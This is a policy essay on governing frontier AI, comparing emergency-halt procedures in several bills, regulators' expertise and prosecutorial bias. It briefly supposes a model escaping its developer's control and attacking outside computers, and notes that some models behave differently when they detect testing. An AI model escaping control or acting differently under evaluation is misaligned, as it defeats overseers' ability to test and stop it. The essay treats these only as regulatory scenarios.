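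In 2012 the government rejected the prosecutorial model and chose to improve the existing one. It merged the Office of Fair Trading with another competition body, separated investigators from decision-makers more clearly, and gave ministers a power to set time limits for investigations. Britain therefore provides no evidence of how a prosecutorial system would have worked there. Other evidence suggests that structure does not determine output. Britain and Germany both used integrated agencies, but the National Audit Office reported in 2016 that British competition authorities had imposed £65 million in fines between 2012 and 2014, while Germany's had imposed almost £1.4 billion.

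Brazil separates investigation from decision within one agency, CADE. Before 2012, officials in two ministries investigated competition cases and CADE decided them. A new law then moved the investigators into CADE as a separate department, the General Superintendence, and left contested decisions to CADE's seven-member tribunal. In *Decision-Making Powers and Institutional Design in Competition Cases* (2014), Martinez and Tavares de Araujo, two former Brazilian competition officials, describe how dividing prosecution from adjudication within the administrative system can both help and hurt efficiency and productivity. They also stress that a design has to fit the resources available.

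Those costs are hard to quantify because the same law also overhauled how Brazil reviewed mergers. Companies had been able to complete a deal and notify the authorities afterwards. Now they had to wait for approval, which could take up to 240 days, or 330 with extensions. Shorter reviews after 2012 could be due as much to the new deadlines and a simplified procedure for easy cases as to combining the agencies.

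Brazil's experience also shows that a system with a separate decision-maker can stop altogether if that body has too few members. CADE's tribunal needs four members to hold a session. In July 2019 it had too few because politicians had not filled its vacancies, and it could not sit again until October. Merger review deadlines were suspended in the meantime. A specialist AI tribunal with few members would face the same risk, and a frontier developer might release one or two models before the government appointed someone.

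### Emergency powers in ordinary agencies

An emergency order can take effect long before the regulator decides the rest of the case. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority did not announce a fine until December 2024, 21 months after the order.

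An agency may not use the powers it has. In competition law, the Commission can order interim measures if it finds a probable breach and a risk of serious and irreparable damage. In October 2019, it used this power against the chipmaker Broadcom for the first time in 18 years. It issued the order 16 weeks after opening the case, almost twice the average gap between the OpenAI releases. The AI Act's interim measures also depend on evidence of a breach.

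American lawmakers have proposed emergency powers specifically for frontier AI. The proposals differ most in whether an official or a judge makes the first decision.

### The FRONTIER Act: an order first

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, that means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without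 meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

In his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers. The emergency power is broader, covering anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years have to retain an outside evaluator for continuing assessment. If that evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to learn of such a risk at a smaller developer some other way, such as from an incident report.

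The procedure has two stages. The Secretary begins with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, not a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses may preside, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. So at this stage the official who stopped the developer's model also decides whether that was justified, although the developer gets to see all the information behind the order.

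A provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a *final order*, which requires a written finding on the facts. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must also apply them. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. The developer can apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

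No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless the developer claims that the procedure or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After the final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge may set it aside only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary" or an abuse of discretion, so a reasonable order will stand even if the judge would have decided differently.

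If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the developer may have lost 45 days, most of the average time between OpenAI's releases, without any judge considering whether the risk was real. The bill does forbid the Secretary to issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

Courts have a larger role in enforcement. A company that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who wilfully defy one face up to 10 years in prison. The Attorney General can ask the same court for an injunction, and the judge must issue one if the company has violated the order or is about to. The company cannot challenge the validity of a final order in that case.

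Commerce can meet these deadlines only if it has people who can assess a frontier model within days. A LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would do this work. The bill does provide for a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary on emergency orders but does not need their agreement.

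Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. She released an outline on 19 November but had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the rewrite would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Wider reporting would probably give Commerce earlier warning of an emergency. Until Trahan publishes new text, the July version remains the best basis for judging the emergency procedure.

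### The AI Kill Switch Act: an order after an incident

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with detailed rules due 90 days after it became law.

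A company would have 15 days to report a serious incident. Homeland Security could then consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials and order the company to slow the system or shut it down. A company that ignored an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the daily maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

A company can carry out a shutdown order faster if it already has a shutdown mechanism. Without one, its engineers might need a week to work out how to turn off every copy of the model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary set a timeline for compliance, but the Kill Switch Act would have made the company prepare in advance.

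The bill's other conditions are narrow. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The system must also have cost more than $100 million to train, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model released last month cannot meet the revenue condition unless the law treats it as a new version of an older system. This is a serious weakness if the newest models are the most dangerous.

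### Anthropic's draft: a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill would not let officials stop a model themselves. The company confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating the draft to lawmakers, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

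The threshold resembles the FRONTIER Act's. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would again have 72 hours to report such a risk to Commerce. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report, says that Commerce could not then suspend the model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

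Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models harder to stop, though that does not make its bill's design wrong. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a *temporary restraining order* without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. If Anthropic's bill kept those rules, Commerce could in principle get an order within a day.

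In March 1979 the US government asked a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge granted a temporary order the next day and a longer injunction 17 days after that, once he had considered evidence from both sides. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper published similar information. The judge had acted quickly, but his orders kept the article out of print for about six months.

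### The restriction on Fable 5

The government has already stopped a frontier model without any of these laws. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), this forced Anthropic to disable the model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government had lifted both restrictions by the end of July.

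Export controls can limit what a company supplies to foreigners abroad and to foreign nationals inside the United States. This is probably why they stopped a model there. A company that serves millions of people online cannot easily check everyone's nationality, so shutting the model down is the safest way to comply.

This emergency power was fast but had almost none of the safeguards in the bills. Export control law did not require Commerce to show an imminent catastrophe, set an end date for the restriction, or offer Anthropic a hearing within a fixed time. The law also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. Thomas reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. He calls the approach improvised and writes that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thinks it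 is working.

The FRONTIER Act would close this route by barring federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. A developer could ask a court to block any attempt to bypass it. Anthropic's draft would also bar other federal agencies from suspending a model. A government might still get around such a clause by giving another reason for the restriction, such as espionage, and the developer would then have to prove what the real reason was.

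### The same emergency under each design

Suppose a model that businesses already use escapes a customer's control on day 0 and begins attacking outside computers. The same day, the developer's outside evaluator concludes that the model could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, but the developer disagrees. Assume that the evaluator and the developer each take all the time the law allows them to report, and that officials then need two days to act.

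Suppose that, in a case under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator reports on day 3 and the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 5. The developer asks for a hearing on day 15, and the Secretary rejects its arguments and issues a final order on day 45. The developer can then sue, and the court must set a schedule within 10 days. If the developer had asked for the hearing on day 5, the Secretary could still have waited until day 35 to decide.

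If the developer does not request a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order after the 10 days, and the developer can go to court about a month earlier. But the Secretary could wait until the provisional order is about to expire. A developer that trusts judges more than the Secretary would have to guess what the Secretary would do.

| Design | Who stops the model | When it stops | When a judge can first review the decision | How long the first order can last |
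|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Day 5 | After the final order, on day 45 in this example | 45 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Day 17 | Day 17, if ordinary federal rules apply | Depends on the order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Day 6, or day 23 if the judge hears both sides first | Before the model stops | 14 days, with one extension, under ordinary federal rules |
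| Export controls | Commerce | Day 2, if officials learn of the attack at once | Possibly never, except on constitutional claims | No limit |

The dates for Anthropic's draft assume that the judge works as fast as the one in the *Progressive* case. Waiting for a company's report can take longer than waiting for a judge. The Kill Switch Act is slower than the FRONTIER Act here only because the company has 15 days to report. Homeland Security could act sooner if a victim told it about the attack, and Congress could shorten the deadline without changing who decides.

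### The cost of stopping a safe model

A mistaken order costs the developer revenue and deprives its customers of a tool that some of them may use for medicine or to defend their own computers. If the danger is real, a delay allows harm, some of it permanent. A legislature has to compare these risks when choosing whether an official or a judge should decide.

Let *q* be the chance that officials are right about the danger. Let *D* be the expected harm from waiting for a judge when they are right, and *W* the cost of the mistaken halts that a judge would prevent when they are wrong. Letting officials act first is better if

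*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *W*.

Suppose a halt costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, and a mistaken order lasts 45 days, so *W* is $900 million. Suppose also that a truly dangerous model has a 0.1% chance each day of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. Each day of delay then adds $100 million in expected harm. If a judge needs 18 days, *D* is $1.8 billion, and officials should act first if their chance of being right is above one in three. If a judge needs only one day, *D* is $100 million, and they should act first only if that chance is above 90%.

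These numbers are invented, and a higher risk of disaster would favour letting officials act alone. The calculation also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, but a judge who has heard only the government's side for a day will probably approve some bad requests. Even if the judge approved all of them, each order would last 14 days before a proper hearing instead of 45, and the threshold would fall only from 90% to 86%. The case for letting officials act alone therefore depends heavily on how long a judge would take, which Congress can influence by keeping a judge on call and setting a deadline.

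Frequent mistakes would also discourage developers and the evaluators they pay from reporting dangers, which the government relies on them to do. If a report can take a model off the market for 45 days, a developer has a reason to define "danger" narrowly and to prefer an evaluator who does the same. As Baker Botts notes, none of the incidents that leading developers have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials will therefore have to predict an event that has never happened, and some of their predictions will be wrong.

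Congress can let a regulator issue immediate orders and still require early review of them. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate at once if it sees an emergency. The airline or pilot then has two days to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether an emergency exists. The Board must answer that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60.

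If the FRONTIER Act used the same deadlines, the model in the example would still stop on day 5, but the developer would have an outside ruling by day 12 instead of waiting until at least day 45 to sue. Finding someone to give that ruling would be difficult. The Board investigates air accidents and has staff who understand aircraft. A reviewer of AI emergencies would have five days to decide whether a model was about to cause a catastrophe, and would need to know enough about models to question both the developer and the government.

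## Expertise: who can judge a technical safety claim

Anyone who reviews an emergency order against a developer will probably have to judge a claim like "our safeguards reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Suppose the risk is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a filter that blocks harmful answers. It reports that its testers attacked these safeguards 1,000 times and never got through.

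### What the decision-maker has to understand

The value of that result depends heavily on how the developer designed the test. A thousand failed attempts by students who each had ten minutes are weak evidence that a trained biologist with a month would also fail. If the testers mostly tried variations of one trick, the developer has learned little about whether other tricks would work.

The decision-maker also needs to know whether the developer's tests measured the model's full capabilities. A model that refuses questions about weapons may still be able to answer them, so evaluators test for that ability with a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. They should also give it the search tools and computing time that a serious attacker would. Even then, some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

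If all 1,000 attacks in a test fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. This is because, if each attack independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. As many as 300 out of 100,000 similar attacks by the public might therefore succeed. The calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the testers, but a determined attacker learns from each failure.

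The test does not cover some dangers. Someone who stole the model's weights could remove the filter, and employees might use the model internally without one.

Whether a risk is "acceptable" is harder still to judge, because no test can show how much risk a society should tolerate. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave them to developers.

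An intelligent outsider can follow all of this with some help. Knowing what to ask is harder, because a developer's report will not list tests that the developer never thought of.

### The case for supervision

An integrated agency has advantages in judging technical claims. Officials who have read five developers' test reports will notice if a sixth developer gave its testers unusually little time. They can explain a technical point to the people deciding the case without calling a witness, and the agency keeps what it learns for the next case. But frontier AI will probably produce few cases, so an agency would learn more from routine contact with developers than from enforcement.

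Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* relies on that kind of contact. It proposes that the law should forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees at every level and observe meetings. At first they would mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

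The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that such supervisors might examine logs of a model's outputs, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and its helpful-only version, among other things. They would normally start with the company's process for managing risk and try to repeat a test only if the result surprised them. The essay mentions that bank supervisors ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Months before anyone suspected a breach, an AI supervisor could ask the developer in the example why it stopped after 1,000 attempts.

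In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The technology changes too fast for rigid rules, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so he wants governments to watch closely before they restrict much.

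Wills concedes that supervisors may defer too much to companies that know more and pay better, let their remit grow beyond the most serious risks, or use their discretion arbitrarily or too vigorously. Companies may not know how to comply, and hackers may target the secrets that supervisors hold. He thinks none of these problems outweighs the benefits. The third condition seems the most doubtful, because it depends on whether a government can hire people who understand the answers to the questions they ask.

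Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also favour close oversight. They recommend that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and move towards detailed rules as knowledge grows. They assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If so, officials can start supervising before they are fully expert. But they would then have to apply broad principles, which require more judgement than detailed rules, when they are least experienced.

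### What courts can learn

Supporters of separate courts reply that judges have long decided technical disputes, and that some judges are specialists. When Germany's Federal Patent Court decides whether a patent is valid, three technically trained judges normally sit with two legally trained ones. Frontier AI cases would not keep such judges busy all year, as patent cases do, but a court could call on part-time technical members when it needed them.

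A generalist judge can appoint neutral experts. In the 1990s, thousands of American women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them immune system diseases. Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996. Two years later, they reported that the evidence did not show such a link.

Neutral experts can also correct an agency. In 1984, the European Commission decided that wood pulp producers had fixed prices, largely because their prices moved together. The EU's Court of Justice commissioned its own experts, who found that normal market conditions could explain the pattern. In 1993, more than eight years after the Commission's decision, the court annulled most of it.

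Each side can also hire experts and attack the other side's evidence. In the US government's antitrust trial against Microsoft in 1999, the company played a video that appeared to show Windows slowing down after a program had removed its web browser. The government's lawyer noticed that details on the screen did not match, and Microsoft had to admit that it had filmed more than one computer. The judge could see that the demonstration was unreliable without understanding operating systems.

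Having to convince an outsider can also make an agency more careful. In 2002, an EU court annulled three Commission decisions to block mergers and criticised the economic reasoning behind them. The Commission then appointed a chief economist and began asking officials from outside a case team to challenge the team's conclusions.

These approaches work less well when a field has not settled on its own methods. Under *Daubert* (1993), a US federal judge must exclude expert evidence that lacks a reliable basis. The judge considers, for example, whether other experts have tested the method and how often it gives the wrong answer. Few evaluations of frontier models have a known error rate. Excluding evaluation evidence would usually hurt the regulator more than the developer, because the regulator has the burden of proof. Courts would also have to find neutral experts in the same small pool that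 regulators and developers use.

### The AI Office's staff and its Scientific Panel

An agency loses its advantage in expertise if it cannot hire experts. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July 2026 that the AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models employed 36 people. To supervise six developers with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's for big banks, the unit would need 90 to 120 people.

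Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined staff of 71 for the Office's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Even if the Commission filled them all, the total would be about 111. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

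The pay gap with industry makes recruitment difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn over $1 million. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and its hiring process takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. An industry-run body could pay market salaries but would be somewhat less independent.

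Experts also need access to the models they study. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that US export controls made the EU wait months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Office's legal power to demand access may be of limited use if another government forbids the developer to grant it.

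The Commission can get some of the knowledge it lacks from the Scientific Panel, to which it appointed 60 experts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists the members, who include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Markus Anderljung, one of Schuett's co-authors. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. While serving, they may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

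The Panel probably includes scientists whom the Office could not afford to employ, but it cannot replace permanent staff. It did not meet in person until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its members could tell the Office whether 1,000 attacks were a serious test, but someone else would have to spend weeks reading the logs.

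### The ARI blueprint: government examiners first

A legislature could also let private firms do some of the examining. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would allow this only gradually, because it finds no healthy market in independent verifiers today. Federal officials would do all the examining at first. One team would test the models, and another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors, would examine each developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because a test can show that a model has become dangerous without the developer responding, while an examination can show that the developer never ran the test.

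The work could then move to private firms in three phases:

1. The government alone examines every developer.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer, which chooses one of them. The government assigns the other.

A type of risk would move to the next phase only after officials certified that enough accredited verifiers could handle it. Even in the third phase, the government would conduct some examinations itself so its staff kept their skills and could repeat a verifier's work. ARI expects the volume of work to make verifiers necessary, and does not assume they will know more than officials.

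Verifiers could check only whether a developer followed its published framework. The government would always judge whether the framework met federal standards, and only the government could impose penalties. In the example, a verifier could confirm that the testers made 1,000 attempts, but officials would decide whether a framework that required only 1,000 was good enough.

ARI also proposes that a developer halt further development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. Doubt would then favour the examiners, whereas in a civil trial it favours the developer. This would protect the public while the experts argued, but it would also pressure a developer to accept an examiner's demand that it believed was wrong.

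In an emergency, senior officials could stop a model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials who knew the model could therefore act first, but to extend the order they would have to justify it to a court without that knowledge.

### How much courts defer to an agency

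When a regulator sues a developer, the judge has no duty to trust the regulator's experts more than the developer's. An integrated agency is in a stronger position because judges defer somewhat to its technical findings.

In the EU, the Commission has a margin of discretion in complex economic and technical assessments. *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), which arose from one of the blocked mergers, sets the limits of that discretion. The court checks whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The court would probably not substitute its own view on whether 1,000 attacks were enough, but it could annul the decision if the Commission had ignored a later test with 50,000. For fines, *KME* also requires the court to carry out an in-depth review.

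EU courts expect regulators to rely on relevant expertise. In 1991, the Court of Justice considered a Commission decision that refused to let a Munich university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had relied on a group of experts, but nothing showed that they knew enough about the chemistry and biology the university wanted to study, so the court declared the decision invalid. A developer could make the same argument if the AI Office assessed a biological risk without consulting a biologist. If the Commission rejected the Scientific Panel's opinion, it would probably have to give reasons of comparable scientific quality, as the EU's lower court required in a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed.

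US courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling concerned questions of law, so judges still generally uphold an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and its technical judgements if they are not arbitrary. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

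If an American statute required developers to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", a judge would decide independently whether that wording let the agency consider a model's economic benefits. The judge would be much more likely to accept the agency's finding on how often attackers could get past a safety filter. Developers would therefore try to present technical disagreements as legal ones. Congress could make this harder by expressly authorising the agency to define "acceptable", which *Loper Bright* allows within limits.

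Deference also raises the cost of hiring badly, because judges will leave some of an understaffed agency's technical mistakes in place.

### Does expertise require the power to decide?

The UK's AI Security Institute has built expertise without the power to fine developers or order them to do anything. Transformer reports that it had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, two and a half times the total staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit a year later. The Institute also had a larger budget, paid more than the usual civil service rates and could hire people of nearly any nationality. Wills suggests that governments can attract talented people by offering them the authority to make decisions, but budget, pay and freedom to hire probably matter more to recruitment than the power to punish.

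The Institute does rely on developers to cooperate. *Dedicated continuous supervision* warns that supervisors who cannot threaten punishment could become "mere well-informed spectators". But a supervisor with a legal right to information and the power to sue also has a credible threat, though a slower one. Wills's argument therefore supports giving experts access to developers more strongly than letting them decide cases.

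A judge with a neutral expert can decide well enough whether a developer ran the tests it promised. The supervisors can give evidence, and the developer's lawyers can expose mistakes that the supervisors' colleagues might share. An urgent order is different because nobody can teach a judge about a new model in a day. Officials who already know the model should be able to order it stopped first and then defend the order in court within days, as ARI proposes.

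Expertise cannot settle what level of risk is acceptable. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help a terrorist, but has no special authority to say how much of that risk the public should accept in exchange for better medicines. A legislature should set the acceptable level as clearly as it can, or name an accountable body to do so. If it does neither, the official or judge who decides the first case will have to set it.

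## Bias: when the investigator also decides

The officials who know a developer best may also be the ones who first suspected it. If they decide the case, or draft the decision that others sign, they are judging their own work. This can lead to prosecutorial bias, which even an honest investigator can have without noticing.

### How investigators come to believe their case

Much of the European debate goes back to a 2004 article by Wouter Wils, a lawyer at the European Commission, called *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function*. *Competition law proceedings before the European Commission* (Slater, Thomas and Waelbroeck, 2008) draws on it and traces prosecutorial bias to three causes.

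One risk is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to accept that evidence too easily. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer skipped some safety tests. Its staff ask for the logs from the three weeks before the release, find no tests and stop there. A team that expected to find no breach might have asked whether the developer had tested a nearly identical version two months earlier. An agency normally opens an investigation because its officials suspect a breach, so their initial belief almost always favours finding one.

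Investigators also want to justify the work they have done. Once a team has sent a formal accusation, dropping the case means telling its superiors that a year's effort was a mistake. Slater and his co-authors call this hindsight bias, but psychologists normally use that term for the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Leslie (2019) discusses that tendency in *Behavioral Economics and Antitrust Law*, and it also matters for AI. After the Hugging Face attack, it is easy to believe that OpenAI should have seen it coming. A judge is as likely to think so as a regulator, so having a separate court decide would not help.

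The last cause of bias is the wish to show results. Slater and colleagues point out that the Commission publishes statistics on its cartel fines, and that in June 2007 Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, announced that three decisions that year had brought in more than €2 billion. Officials under pressure to show results might pursue doubtful cases or inflate fines. An AI regulator would have few cases to prove itself with, so it could face intense pressure to win the first one.

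These tendencies can reinforce each other. *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway* (De Cooman, 2024) borrows the term "diagnostic momentum" from medicine, where a doctor may continue a senior colleague's treatment without asking whether new information has made it wrong. A junior AI Office official who inherits a case from the head of the unit could do the same.

Coffeng's doctoral research at Utrecht University provides some direct evidence about regulators' staff. In an online experiment, 339 supervisory officers generally thought they were less biased than other people, and telling them about the risks of bias did not change this. In a second experiment, 47 groups had to combine what their members knew to reach a decision. Only a fifth found the best answer, and most groups were swayed by the majority's initial preference. So an agency probably can't solve the problem with a training course, or by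 having a committee decide instead of one official. The experiments do not show how often real cases go wrong.

### Wils and his critics

Wils compares the Commission's integrated system with one in which it would have to prosecute cases before the EU courts. He considers accuracy, where the main concern is prosecutorial bias, and administrative cost, including whether prosecuting in court would be slower or more expensive.

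A separate court should make fewer wrong findings against companies. But in every contested case, its judges have to learn a file that the case team already knows, even if the company would have accepted the agency's decision. An integrated agency therefore saves less work the more often companies appeal. If they nearly always do, the agency's decision is mostly an extra stage before the court's. Frontier developers can afford to appeal, so the saving may be smaller for AI than for most regulation.

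According to Slater and colleagues, Wils seems to think that the Commission would have to hand its decisions over to the courts only if the penalties included prison. He takes a similar position in a later article, *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, arguing that human rights law gives no reason to abandon the integrated system as long as the EU's General Court actually carries out a full review. He thinks the Commission's internal checks are useful but get their full force from the possibility of this review. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, describes him as a long-serving legal expert at the Commission who spent more than a decade as a hearing officer there, so he knows the procedure from the inside but is also defending his own employer's powers.

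Slater and his co-authors, two of whom worked at a law firm, reach the opposite conclusion. They want an independent tribunal to make the first decision whenever the Commission seeks a large fine. At the time, experienced officials from outside the case team reviewed some cases before the Commission sent an accusation, but cartel cases were in principle exempt. The commissioners were free to discuss a pending case with the staff who had investigated it. Their best argument is that nobody can measure the effect of bias by reading the decision, because a decision can be clear, well reasoned and supported by evidence either when the case was strong or when a biased team had good lawyers.

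Full review directly helps only in cases that get to court. *Due Process in Competition Proceedings* (Ginsburg and Owings) notes that most competition matters end before the competition authority. Review can still influence those cases if the agency expects judges to be strict. An article in Competition Policy International (2018) credits greater intervention by British courts with improving the UK authority's investigations, and argues that the General Court could reduce confirmation bias at the Commission in the same way. But an AI regulator might wait years for its first judgment, and would have little to learn from until then.

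### One investigator or two advocates

A simple version of the economic model in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows why it can be cheaper to pay two people to argue opposite sides than to pay one investigator to look for evidence on both.

Suppose a regulator has put temporary restrictions on a model and can now ban the model, lift the restrictions or leave them in place. There may be evidence that the model is dangerous, evidence that it is safe, both or neither. Searching for either kind costs *K*, and each search succeeds with probability *x*. Nobody can observe how hard anyone searched, so pay can depend only on the decision. If the searches find evidence on one side only, the regulator follows it. If they find nothing, or evidence on both sides, the restrictions stay and nobody gets paid, because an investigator who was paid for that outcome could collect the money without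 searching.

Take a single investigator who earns *w* whenever the regulator bans the model or lifts the restrictions. If she searches one side, she can expect *w* × *x* − *K*. If she searches both, the chance of finding evidence on exactly one side is 2*x*(1 − *x*), so she can expect 2*w* × *x*(1 − *x*) − 2*K*. Searching both sides is worth her while only if

*w* × *x*(1 − 2*x*) ≥ *K*.

Now suppose there are two advocates. One earns *w* if the regulator bans the model, and the other earns *w* if it lifts the restrictions. Each gets paid if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, so each will search if

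*w* × *x*(1 − *x*) ≥ *K*.

If *x* is 0.4, the single investigator needs a reward of at least 12.5*K*. She earns it 48% of the time, so her expected pay is 6*K*, three times what the two searches cost. Each advocate needs only about 4.2*K* and earns it 24% of the time, so their expected pay is *K* each, or 2*K* for both. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no reward will persuade the single investigator to search both sides.

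An investigator who searches for evidence on both sides is expensive because her second search can lose her the reward for her first. If she has evidence that the model is dangerous and then finds evidence that it is safe, the restrictions stay and she gets nothing. An advocate doesn't have this problem, because more evidence for her side can only help her.

The result assumes that one side's success does not affect the other's chance of success, that nobody can forge evidence, that the regulator cannot fine people for failing to find any, and that someone neutral makes the decision. Public officials do not usually earn a bonus for each ban, but promotions and praise can have a similar effect if they go to the people who win cases.

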